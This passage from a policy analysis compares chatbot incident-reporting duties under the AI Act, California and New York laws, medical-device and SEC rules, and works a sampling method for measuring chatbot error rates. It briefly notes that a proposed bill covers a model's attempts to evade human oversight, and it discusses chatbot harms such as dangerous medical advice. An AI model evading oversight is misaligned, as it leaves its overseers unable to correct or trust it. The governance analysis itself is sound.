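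Operators must have a procedure to stop their chatbots from producing content that encourages suicide or self-harm, and must publish it on their websites. They must also refer users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis service. From July 2027, they must report to California's Office of Suicide Prevention each year how many referrals they made in the previous calendar year and describe their procedures for responding to suicidal thoughts. The reports must not identify users, and the office will publish data from them on its website.

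The number of referrals is a poor measure of how often a chatbot fails. Suppose two chatbots each have 10,000 conversations with suicidal users. One refers 9,000 of them to a crisis line and the other refers 3,000. The second chatbot left seven times as many people without a referral, but a reader who saw only the referrals might think it had fewer users in danger. To tell the difference, the state would need the number of such conversations, which the law does not require operators to report. An operator also has no duty to report that a particular user died.

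| Law | Who reports | Trigger | Deadline | Recipient | Does the public see the report? | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk systems | Serious incident | 2, 10 or 15 days | National authority or AI Office | No duty to publish | High-risk rules start in December 2027 and August 2028 |
| AI Act, Article 55 | Providers of the most powerful general-purpose models | Serious incident | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under the code | AI Office | No duty to publish | In force |
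| California SB 53 | Frontier developers | Critical safety incident | 15 days, or 24 hours for imminent danger | Office of Emergency Services | Only an anonymous annual summary | In force |
| New York RAISE Act | Large frontier developers | Critical safety incident | 72 hours | Office in the Department of Financial Services | No duty to publish | Starts in January 2027 |
| California SB 243 | Operators of companion chatbots | None; the report is annual | Yearly from July 2027 | Office of Suicide Prevention | Yes, the office publishes data from it | In force, but no reports due yet |

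### When a health chatbot is a medical device

Medical-device law has a much older reporting system, which covers smaller harms than the state AI laws do. In the United States, a manufacturer generally must tell the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) within 30 days of learning information that reasonably suggests its device may have caused or contributed to a death or serious injury. It must also report a malfunction that would probably cause such harm if it happened again, even if no one was hurt. The FDA publishes most of these reports in a searchable database, with patients' details removed.

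These rules cover a chatbot only if it is a medical device, which depends mainly on the use its maker intends. Software intended to diagnose or treat a disease is generally a device, while software that merely encourages healthy habits is not. A company that sold a chatbot to diagnose skin cancer from photographs would have to report a missed cancer that led to serious injury. Mengesha and colleagues write that, as of May 2026, the FDA had not approved any chatbot to diagnose, treat or cure a mental health disorder.

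A test based on intended use gives companies a reason to disclaim medical uses, as OpenAI does for ChatGPT. If two chatbots gave the same dangerous advice to the same patient, only the company selling its chatbot for diagnosis would have to report it. But the FDA can also consider advertising when it decides what a product is for, so a disclaimer is not decisive. Florida cites an advertisement in which ChatGPT helps people manage their healthcare. This might be relevant evidence, but it would not be enough by itself, because managing appointments is different from diagnosing a disease.

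The EU also relies on the maker's intended purpose to decide whether a product is a medical device. Makers must generally report serious incidents within 15 days, but the limit is 10 days for a death or an unexpected serious decline in health, and two days for a serious threat to public health. To avoid duplicate reports, Article 73 of the AI Act will require makers of high-risk medical devices to report only breaches of fundamental rights under that Act. They will report injuries to patients only under the medical-device rules.

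### Five errors under these laws

The table below assumes that each error comes from a general-purpose chatbot, such as ChatGPT, that runs on a model covered by Article 55 and is used in the EU or the relevant state.

| Error | AI Act, Article 73 | AI Act, Article 55 | SB 53 and RAISE | SB 243 | Medical-device rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented court citation | No | No | No | No | No |
| Defamatory falsehood | No | Possibly, as a breach of data protection law | No | No | No |
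| Medical advice followed by hospital treatment | No | Yes, if the harm was serious and the model probably contributed | No | No | Only if the maker intends a medical use |
| Suicide after long conversations | No | Yes, if the model probably contributed | No | Only any crisis referrals, as part of a yearly total | Only if the maker intends a medical use |
| Delusion without physical injury | No | Possibly, if the harm to mental health was serious | No | No | Only if the maker intends a medical use and the illness was serious |

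The invented citation is the easiest error to classify, because it injures nobody and a lawyer's use of a chatbot for research is not high-risk under the Act. An AI system that helps a judge research and interpret the law is high-risk, so the same false citation could eventually matter more when a judge uses the system than when a lawyer does. Even then, somebody would have to show that it led to one of the four serious results, for example by depriving a person of a fair trial.

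A defamatory falsehood might count as a breach of EU law that protects fundamental rights, because the GDPR requires companies to keep personal data accurate. ChatGPT's false story that Arve Hjalmar Holmen had murdered two of his sons is a plausible example. OpenAI could reply that no regulator has found a breach, or that one false answer is too minor for rules designed around systemic risks. Article 55 of the AI Act does not settle either point.

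Medical advice is harder to classify because many people who consult a chatbot are already ill. Scott Winters alleges that ChatGPT discouraged him from seeking treatment before a near-fatal blood clot. If the same thing happened in France, OpenAI would have to learn that the user had gone to hospital and then judge whether its model had probably contributed. A company that disputes causation in court is unlikely to concede it readily to a regulator. But the code of practice requires a report when a link is reasonably likely, which is a lower standard than the one for liability.

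A suicide has the strongest case for being reportable in Europe, because someone has died and the conversations may show what the chatbot said. In California, the same death falls outside SB 53 because one death does not count as a catastrophe under that law and a harmful conversation is not normally a loss of control. If the chatbot had shown the person a crisis number, the company would include the referral in its yearly total under SB 243, but the report would not show that the person had died.

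Delusions fall mostly outside the rules because their harm is often social or financial. Of the 185 reports of mental harm that Morrin and colleagues analysed, 39 mentioned a hospital admission and four a death by suicide. Those might all count as serious incidents, but at least 142 reports, or 77 per cent, mentioned neither. Some of these might still qualify as serious harm to mental health, but the company would have to judge this without a medical examination.

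A company could fairly object to reporting every such case, because ChatGPT has hundreds of millions of users and a regulator could not read a report of every wrong answer. Current thresholds avoid that problem by excluding nearly all errors. They also treat each error separately, so a false drug dose given to 100,000 people would not have to be reported until it seriously harmed one of them.

### Rules in other countries

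Schwab and colleagues examined laws, guidance, strategies and draft bills in twenty jurisdictions that have no leading AI developer of their own. The sample includes the EU, France, Germany, Brazil, India, Japan and the United Kingdom, but not the United States or China. Of 105 records on incident reporting for general-purpose AI, 78 were confirmed absences, meaning the researchers looked for a provision and established that none existed. The other 27 required or recommended some kind of report.

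The 74 per cent figure for absences is a share of records rather than countries, and a jurisdiction can have several records. Eight of the twenty jurisdictions had no reporting duty: Canada, Chile, Nigeria, Peru, South Africa, Switzerland, Taiwan and the United Arab Emirates. France and Germany had only the duties in EU law. The other ten had provisions of their own, many of them voluntary or unfinished.

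To work, a reporting duty needs a recipient, a trigger, a deadline and a consequence for failing to report. Of the 27 provisions, 19 stated no consequence. Only three had both a deadline and a consequence: Article 73, the July 2026 amendment that redirects some of its reports, and a Brazilian rule that gives courts 72 hours to report harm from their own use of generative AI. Mengesha and colleagues wrote that, as of May 2026, no jurisdiction other than the EU, California and New York required or even encouraged reports of AI incidents. The Brazilian rule shows that this was slightly overstated, but it covers public bodies, not chatbot companies. Schwab and colleagues found no binding duty in force outside the EU for providers to report serious AI incidents.

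Several countries take reports of AI incidents through channels they built for other purposes. South Korea has a general AI law, but the country's only provision for reporting such incidents is in voluntary guidelines for financial companies. An unusual strength of those guidelines is that companies should report when an AI incident may be about to happen. In India, companies must report some AI-related cyberattacks within six hours. Such channels are quick to set up, but they keep their original reporting criteria, so an AI failure that causes no data breach, service outage or suspicious payment may not meet any of them. A typical example would be a bank's chatbot inventing a loan condition.

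India has also proposed a national database of AI incidents in which reporting would carry no threat of a penalty. Schwab and colleagues describe India as the only jurisdiction in the sample that deliberately left out a penalty. This might bring in more reports, but companies could still choose not to report.

These findings help explain the cases in Australia and Canada. Australia had only soft-law guidance on AI incidents, so OpenAI broke no binding reporting rule of the kind surveyed when it waited 29 days to tell the government about the Medicare breach. Canada had no reporting provision. The survey covered only rules aimed at general-purpose AI, so other laws, such as those on privacy or cybersecurity, may still have applied.

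A second survey reached a similar result by a different method. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) assessed 24 countries and found that fewer than 30 per cent (at most seven) had fairly stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses.

### Risks that companies must disclose to investors

Companies registered with the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) must describe their material risks, the ones that would matter to investors, in a public report every year. They must update it each quarter if the risks change materially. To decide whether a possible event is material, American courts weigh both how likely it is and how much it would matter to the whole company.

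Whether a company must tell its investors can therefore depend on its size. Suppose a lawsuit over a chatbot has a 10 per cent chance of costing its maker $500 million, an expected loss of $50 million. For a company with revenue of $200 million, that is a quarter of a year's revenue, and its investors would want to know. For a company with revenue of $400 billion, it is about 0.01 per cent. Investors in a company of that size might still care if the lawsuit threatened an important product, but an injury to one user will rarely matter to them.

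US securities law treats silence and misleading statements differently. Since a 2024 Supreme Court decision, private investors generally cannot sue under the main anti-fraud rule over a pure omission, although the SEC can still act. But a warning that something may happen can be a misleading half-truth if the company knows it already has. In 2019, Facebook paid $100 million to settle SEC charges that it had given investors such a warning about the misuse of users' data. Allmendinger and colleagues explain that American courts disagree about how far this principle extends and that the Supreme Court has left the question open.

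#### Filings compared with 1,901 incidents

Allmendinger and colleagues tested whether companies had warned investors about the kinds of harm that their AI systems later caused. They collected 9,001 incidents from the three main public databases, covering January 2016 to September 2026, and 18,229 filings by 328 companies. They used language models to sort the incidents and the warnings into the same 24 types of risk, such as privacy, discrimination and false or misleading information. On samples of 100 incidents and 100 passages, the main model's labels agreed closely with a human's.

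The researchers excluded 6,771 incidents because no company that files with the SEC had provided or deployed the system, and another 329 because the company lacked a suitable filing before or after the event. For the remaining 1,901, they checked the filing in force when the incident began and the next one.

| When the company disclosed the incident's type of risk | Incidents | Share |
|---|---|---|
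| Before and after the incident | 845 | 44.5% |
| Only after | 99 | 5.2% |
| Only before | 7 | 0.4% |
| Neither before nor after | 950 | 50.0% |

Disclosure depended heavily on the kind of harm. Companies disclosed the relevant type of risk for 67 per cent of system failures, which include software errors, false information and security weaknesses. They did so for only 2 per cent of what the researchers call social system harms, such as disinformation, damage to the news media and concentration of power. Allmendinger and colleagues suggest that companies disclose a harm when somebody can make them pay for it. A customer can sue over a faulty product more easily than any one person can sue over less reliable news. This explanation fits the pattern, but the study looked only at disclosures, not at what the incidents cost the companies.

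The 67 per cent figure covers more than chatbots. It includes crashes involving Tesla's driver-assistance features, and all 36 of the system failures that companies had disclosed in 2016 to 2019 were Tesla's. The figures for individual risk types are more relevant to chatbots. Companies missed between 30 and 42 per cent of incidents involving false or misleading information, which was one of the better-covered types. For toxic content, and for overreliance and unsafe use, they missed between 55 and 64 per cent. Alphabet, Meta and Snap largely did not disclose the risk that people would rely unsafely on their chatbots. Companies have therefore told investors more about chatbot errors than about harm to people who trust chatbots.

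Companies themselves reported 33 of the incidents, fewer than 2 per cent. They reported 27 in current filings, which announce particular events between regular reports, and six in annual or quarterly reports.

The share of incidents with no matching disclosure fell from 68 per cent in 2022 to 26 per cent in the first half of 2026, but companies do not seem to have learned much from their own errors. Allmendinger and colleagues found 972 cases in which a company began to disclose a new type of AI risk, and only 6 per cent came within a year of an incident of that type at the same company. More than a quarter came in the first three months of 2024, the first season of annual reports after ChatGPT had been on the market for a full year. Companies appear to have added similar warnings at about the same time because AI had become an obvious subject for a warning.

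#### Why a general warning counts

The study counts an incident as covered if the company had named that type of risk, however vaguely. Microsoft had told investors that "AI algorithms may be flawed", and the study counted this as a warning about Bing Chat's hallucinations. For Gemini's message to Vidhay Reddy, the matching warning was a mention of "harmful content" in a list of AI risks. Alphabet's next annual report added only "violation of rights of publicity" to the list, which was unrelated to the message.

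This rule is generous because nobody writing a report in January can name a message that a chatbot will produce in November, so every company would fail a test that required such detail. But because the rule is generous, the filings can be said to cover half at most.

A check by the researchers shows how much a stricter rule would change the result. Two language models read 94 of the covered incidents beside the matching warnings. One of them judged that 46 warnings described the harm for the same kind of AI system, 43 described it only in general terms, and five did not describe it at all. If those 94 were typical, specific warnings would cover about

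845 × 46/94 ≈ 414 incidents

or 22 per cent of the 1,901. More than half of the specific warnings in the sample came from Tesla, which describes crashes in some detail. At Alphabet, only five of 27 incidents had one.

Allmendinger and colleagues also tried looser rules. Under one, a warning about any risk in the same broad area counted, so a sentence about inaccurate chatbot answers would cover harm to the news media. Under the loosest, a warning about any AI harm covered every AI incident.

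| What counts as a match | All incidents missed | System failures missed | Social system harms missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same type of risk (24 types) | 50% | 33% | 98% |
| Same broad area (7 areas) | 42% | 33% | 58% |
| Any AI harm | 26% | 20% | 33% |

The overall result changes only moderately under the middle rule, but the contrast between kinds of harm shrinks from 65 percentage points to 25. The 2 per cent figure therefore depends on treating disinformation and damage to the news media as separate from ordinary inaccuracy. This separation is sensible, because an investor warned about wrong answers would not expect a newspaper to lose its readers. Under the loosest rule, a quarter of the incidents still have no match, because the companies involved had not warned investors about any AI harm.

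Investor disclosure also misses some of the most important chatbot companies. Allmendinger and colleagues linked OpenAI to more incidents than any company in their sample except Alphabet, but OpenAI was privately owned and filed no such reports. Anthropic was also private during the study period. It went public in November 2026, as the Associated Press reported in *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever*, and must now describe its material risks every year. Those disclosures will include Claude's errors only if they could matter to Anthropic's shareholders.

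## How a duty to disclose chatbot errors could work

The AI Act and the American state laws don't require a company to publish how often its chatbot gives false or dangerous answers. According to *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, researchers who study AI governance generally support incident reporting. They disagree about how much companies should have to report. The bills now before the US Congress mostly concern catastrophes. A duty that covered ordinary errors would need rules on how to count them, who sees the figures and who checks them.

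### Which errors trigger a report

*AI Incidents* (Dixon and Frase, 2025), written for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), proposes requiring companies to report every incident and near miss. Reporting unsafe conditions that haven't yet led to an event would be voluntary. For a chatbot, a wrong drug dose that a pharmacist catches would be a near miss, while a known tendency to confuse two drugs would be an unsafe condition.

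Near misses can reveal a danger before anyone is hurt and show what prevented the harm. But a chatbot company rarely learns whether, for example, a pharmacist caught a wrong dose. A workable trigger for disclosure would therefore have to depend on what the chatbot said, such as recommending a dose above the safe maximum, rather than on what the user did next.

The federal bills are narrower. In June 2026 Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026) in the House of Representatives. It would require developers of certain models to report events to the Secretary of Commerce, including, according to PYMNTS, a model's attempts to evade human oversight. The *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026), from Rep. Trahan's office, shows that the FRONTIER Act, introduced in July, had four triggers close to those in California's SB 53. *Congress moves at tech pace*,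 a commentary on the bill, notes that three of the four require no harm. This improves on California's law, but ordinary wrong answers would normally fit none of the four.

Existing laws also treat each error separately. A comparison cited by Schwab and colleagues found this gap in both SB 53 and the AI Act. A new duty could close it by requiring companies to report a fault once it has affected a cumulative total of, say, 1,000 users.

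Another House bill, H.R. 9333, would have the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) support voluntary reporting of AI flaws, according to the text published by the House Science Committee (2026). Experience with medicines suggests that voluntary reports would miss most errors. *Under-reporting of adverse drug reactions* (Hazell and Shakir, 2006) reviewed 37 studies from 12 countries that compared the side effects found by intensive monitoring with those reported to the authorities. The median share that went unreported was 94 per cent overall and 85 per cent in studies of specific serious reactions to specific drugs.

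If 94 per cent of reactions go unreported, each report represents about 17 reactions (1 ÷ 0.06). In the middle half of the studies, the unreported share ranged from 82 to 98 per cent, so a report could represent between about 6 and 50 reactions. *Factors Associated with Underreporting of Adverse Drug Reactions by Health Care Professionals* (García-Abeijon, Costa and colleagues, 2023) updates an earlier review that found a strong link between underreporting and health professionals' knowledge and attitudes.

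Unlike a doctor, a chatbot company usually has a record of its conversations, so it can look for wrong answers without waiting for anyone to complain. But a doctor may see the patient fall ill, and the company usually doesn't. Companies can therefore measure bad answers much better than they can measure the injuries that follow.

### Errors as a share of conversations

In 2026, Sidhu and colleagues published a template for incident reports. It has fields for the number of users and non-users affected, each marked as known, estimated or unknown, but none for the number of people who could have been affected. Dixon and Frase include the size of the exposed population among their measures of severity, along with how often the harm occurs, how long it lasts and whether anyone can remedy it. Even so, a form about one event can't show how often such events happen.

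Mengesha and colleagues conclude that some harms, such as those involving chatbots and self-harm, are too diffuse or private for individual reports to capture. For these, they recommend surveys and data from the companies that run the systems. A disclosure duty could therefore require companies to report severe events and, at regular intervals, an error rate measured on a random sample of conversations.

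Reporting a rate also helps answer the objection that honest companies would look worst. Suppose company A checks 30,000 random conversations and finds three dangerous answers, while company B checks 3,000 and finds none. B looks safer by count, but A can be 95 per cent confident that its true rate is below about 1 in 3,900, while B can only be that confident that its rate is below about 1 in 1,000. If a regulator compared these upper limits, B would look worse until it checked more conversations.

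The same rule weakens a company's incentive to stop looking for errors, which is a serious problem with any duty that starts only when the company learns of one. But the company could still grade its own answers leniently.

### Who receives the report

Moran's bill would keep reports from the public, according to PolicyRisk's summary, *AI Incident Reporting Act*. The Commerce Department would have to tell Congress about the most serious threats within 48 hours. Confidentiality makes sense for a report explaining how to defeat a safety filter, but it would leave customers unable to compare chatbots. Affected users need a different kind of report, such as the direct notices that 42 attorneys general requested in 2025.

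The best evidence for making companies publish safety failures comes from mining. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 requires mining companies that file with the SEC to include injuries and safety citations in their regular reports to investors, and to file a separate notice when they receive an "imminent danger order" for a particularly serious breach. Chicago Booth's *Is Dodd-Frank an Instrument of Social Change?* describes a study that compared these companies' mines with mines whose owners were not subject to the rule. The study found that the rule led to about 11 per cent fewer citations and 13 per cent fewer injuries, while productivity fell by 0.9 per cent.

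The same safety records were already on a government website, so the improvement came from putting them where investors would see them. The researchers call SEC filings "effectively the billboards of the financial community". When a citation appeared in a filing as well as on the website, the typical fall in the company's share price was 1.4 percentage points larger. Mining companies could have lowered their injury figures by underreporting, but citations, which government inspectors write, also fell.

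Chatbots have no equivalent of the mine inspector. Mining injuries also happen on the company's own site, to people it employs or supervises, while chatbot users are hurt at home. A chatbot company could therefore improve its published figures by changing its definitions or by learning less about its users, and outsiders would struggle to notice.

General warnings to investors seem to work less well than figures. Allmendinger and colleagues cite research that found a company's cybersecurity warnings used to help predict later breaches. That link weakened after the SEC issued guidance in 2011 and companies began to warn about breaches whether or not they were especially exposed. AI warnings may be becoming less informative in the same way, since the share of S&P 500 companies naming AI as a material risk rose from 12 per cent in 2023 to 72 per cent in 2025. Allmendinger and colleagues argue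 for "double materiality", under which companies would also disclose harm to other people, even if it never costs investors money. Such a rule would have to require numbers to avoid producing more boilerplate.

### How soon to report

Moran's bill would give companies seven days to report an incident after discovering it, and the July version of the FRONTIER Act would give them 72 hours. OpenAI would have had to notify Australia about the Medicare breach 22 days earlier than it did under a seven-day limit, and 26 days earlier under a 72-hour limit.

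OpenAI said it had wanted to finish its investigation first. Sidhu and colleagues' template would mostly remove that excuse, because it has separate initial, follow-up and final reports, linked by a shared number. In the initial report, a company has to include only what it can reasonably know at that stage, and it can mark a date as estimated or unknown.

It took 54 days for OpenAI's staff to learn of the breach, and no reporting deadline would have shortened that delay. Sidhu and colleagues suggest that companies set targets for how quickly they detect incidents, and decide in advance on a consequence for missing a target, such as an outside audit.

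The end of an incident also needs a clear definition. Sidhu and colleagues point out that "end date" in the European Commission's template could mean the day the company fixed the system or the day the harm stopped. Their own template uses the day the system returned to normal. Someone may keep taking the wrong dose for weeks after the company has corrected the chatbot's answer, so a report should also give the date the company warned the people affected.

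### Protecting those who report

Since 1976 NASA has run the Aviation Safety Reporting System, through which American pilots, air traffic controllers and other aviation staff can report mistakes and near misses they might otherwise keep quiet about. NASA removes identifying details before it shares the reports. The Federal Aviation Administration, which can suspend a pilot's licence, generally may not use a report against the person who sent it. It also waives the penalty for many unintentional violations if the pilot filed a report within ten days. Accidents and crimes don't qualify for this protection.

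The Federation of American Scientists has proposed a confidential federal hub for AI incidents, probably run by NIST and modelled partly on aviation. Companies, researchers and the public could use it. *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting* (Dixon and Frase, 2024) also calls for voluntary and citizen reports alongside mandatory ones.

The comparison with aviation fails in several ways. An engineer at a chatbot company doesn't share the user's danger the way a pilot shares the passengers'. An anonymous report is hard to trace when thousands of pilots fly similar aircraft, but only a handful of people may know about a particular fault in a chatbot's self-harm filter. Voluntary reports also can't show how common a problem is, in aviation or anywhere else.

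Employees may still be the only people who know that a company has ignored a warning. Sidhu and colleagues looked for internal escalation or whistleblowing channels in the published safety frameworks of 11 AI developers and found clear descriptions in only four, those of Anthropic, G42, OpenAI and xAI. The other developers may have channels that their frameworks don't mention.

Companies, too, have reason to fear reporting, since state attorneys general have cited OpenAI's own disclosures against it. Moran's bill would give companies confidentiality but also impose civil penalties of up to $2 million per violation, with each further day counted as a separate violation. A company that reported 22 days late, as OpenAI would have done under a seven-day limit, could owe about $44 million. Confidentiality should not extend to error rates, because customers need them to choose between chatbots.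 A better compromise would keep employees' accounts and security details confidential but publish the statistics.

### Who checks the figures

CSET recommends an independent investigative agency, because some facts about an incident may not be apparent when the company files its report. The bills in Congress deal mainly with testing models. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) explain in *The strongest AI bills yet* that the SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside AI companies, while the MONITOR Act and the revised FRONTIER Act would rely on independent verification organisations. An auditor that depends on a company's fees may be reluctant to embarrass it. The July version of the FRONTIER Act therefore also called for a yearly government report on whether the audit industry was still independent.

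Some auditors may be in place before Congress acts. According to Hashim and colleagues, a White House body called the SI Force has given frontier developers until 31 December 2026 to hire external safety auditors. But an auditor hired to look for catastrophic risks might not check answers about drug doses. To check those answers, the auditor would need to choose the sample of conversations and regrade some of them without seeing the company's grades.

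Some evidence suggests that publishing such results works. Allmendinger and colleagues cite a study in which AI providers narrowed the gaps in their systems' error rates after an independent audit made the gaps public.

### A quarterly report for 100 million users

Imagine a chatbot with 100 million weekly users, each of whom has five conversations a week. Over a 13-week quarter, that makes 6.5 billion conversations. (All the company's figures in this example are invented.)

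The company first has to decide how many conversations to check. If a dangerous answer occurs in one conversation in 10,000, the chance that a random sample of n conversations contains at least one is 1 − 0.9999ⁿ. For that chance to reach 95 per cent,

n = ln 0.05 ÷ ln 0.9999 ≈ 29,956

or about 30,000 conversations. At two minutes each, checking them would take 1,000 hours.

A sample of that size would probably reveal that the error exists, but not how common it is. To estimate the rate to within 20 per cent either way, the company would need

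1.96² ÷ (0.2² × 0.0001) ≈ 960,000 conversations

and 32,000 hours. To have an 80 per cent chance of noticing that the rate had doubled since the previous quarter, it would need about 235,000 conversations in each quarter.

A cheaper approach is to check a modest sample of everything and extra samples of risky topics.

| Conversations and error | Total in the quarter | Checked | Errors found | Rate (95% confidence interval) | Estimated errors in the quarter |
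|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All topics: significant false statement | 6.5 billion | 30,000 | 1,200 | 4.0% (3.8–4.2%) | 250–270 million |
| All topics: dangerous answer | 6.5 billion | 30,000 | 3 | 0.01% (0.002–0.03%) | 130,000–1.9 million |
| Drug doses: wrong dose | 20 million | 10,000 | 120 | 1.2% (1.0–1.4%) | 200,000–280,000 |
| Signs of suicidal intent: unsafe reply | 2 million | 20,000 | 60 | 0.30% (0.22–0.38%) | 4,500–7,500 |

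The interval for drug doses comes from the usual formula:

1.2% ± 1.96 × √(0.012 × 0.988 ÷ 10,000) ≈ 1.2% ± 0.2%

Three dangerous answers are too few for this formula, so that row uses an exact method. Even so, its upper limit is more than ten times its lower limit. The sample of drug questions has a third as many conversations but gives a much narrower range, because errors are more common there.

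The intervals cover only random sampling error. If an auditor regraded some of the drug conversations and found that the company's reviewers had caught just 80 per cent of the wrong doses, the true rate would be about 1.2 ÷ 0.8 = 1.5 per cent, which lies outside the published interval.

A classifier also has to find the conversations about suicide, and it will miss some. If it missed one in ten, about 220,000 would remain among the 6.5 billion conversations it didn't flag, and a random sample of 30,000 of those would contain only about one. An auditor could instead check the conversations that the classifier almost flagged, where misses are more likely.

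#### Severe events and corrections

The report would also list the severe events that the company had learned about. Suppose it knew of 12 deaths or serious injuries that followed a relevant conversation, seven from users or relatives, three from the news and two from its own monitoring. If it was missing 85 per cent of cases, as in the studies of serious drug reactions, the true total would be 12 ÷ 0.15 = 80. Nobody knows what share of cases chatbot companies miss, but the list of sources would show readers that most of the 12 had reached the company by chance.

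The company would report when each known fault began, when it was detected and when it ended. Suppose an update on 3 April caused the chatbot to give the wrong dose of a children's medicine, and the company noticed on 1 May and fixed it on 8 May. Detection would have taken 28 days and correction another seven. If 400 people a day had asked about the medicine, 14,000 would have received a wrong answer, most of them before the company knew. The report should also list faults that the company hasn't fixed. Otherwise, a company could lower its average correction time by leaving the hardest faults unfixed.

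This format would also keep reports from overwhelming regulators, which is one objection to requiring them. If the company reported each of about 240,000 wrong doses separately and officials spent ten minutes on each report, reading them would take 40,000 hours a quarter. The table puts them all in one row, so the regulator could concentrate on the 12 severe events and any rate that had risen.

#### Private conversations

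In this example, reviewers would read 60,000 conversations. That is about one in 108,000 overall, but one in 100 of the conversations that show signs of suicidal intent. The people with the most reason to want privacy would therefore be the most likely to have their conversations read.

Sidhu and colleagues recommend informed consent or strong anonymisation, and warn that attackers can sometimes recover identities from anonymised data. Asking for consent would make the sample less representative if people in distress refused more often. Removing details can protect the user but hide the error, because a reviewer can't judge a dose without knowing the patient's age and other medicines. Reviewers could work alongside auditors on the company's secure systems and send the regulator only totals. That would reduce the risk of a leak, but strangers would still be reading users' conversations.

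#### Smaller companies

The sample size needed hardly depends on how many people use the chatbot. A start-up with a million conversations a quarter would need nearly the same sample of 30,000 as a company with 6.5 billion. At $50 an hour, the basic check would cost $50,000 a quarter, which is trivial for OpenAI but could pay for an extra employee at a small firm.

The July version of the FRONTIER Act set different requirements for developers of different sizes, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). Size alone would be a poor basis for rules on chatbot errors, because a small companion app for lonely teenagers could be far more dangerous than a large shop's help desk. A small firm could instead spread the 30,000 checks over a year, which would cut the cost by three-quarters but could delay the discovery of a new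 fault by months. It could also rely on its provider's tests of the underlying model, but it would still have to check its own service, because the firm's instructions, documents and filters can introduce errors that the provider never sees.
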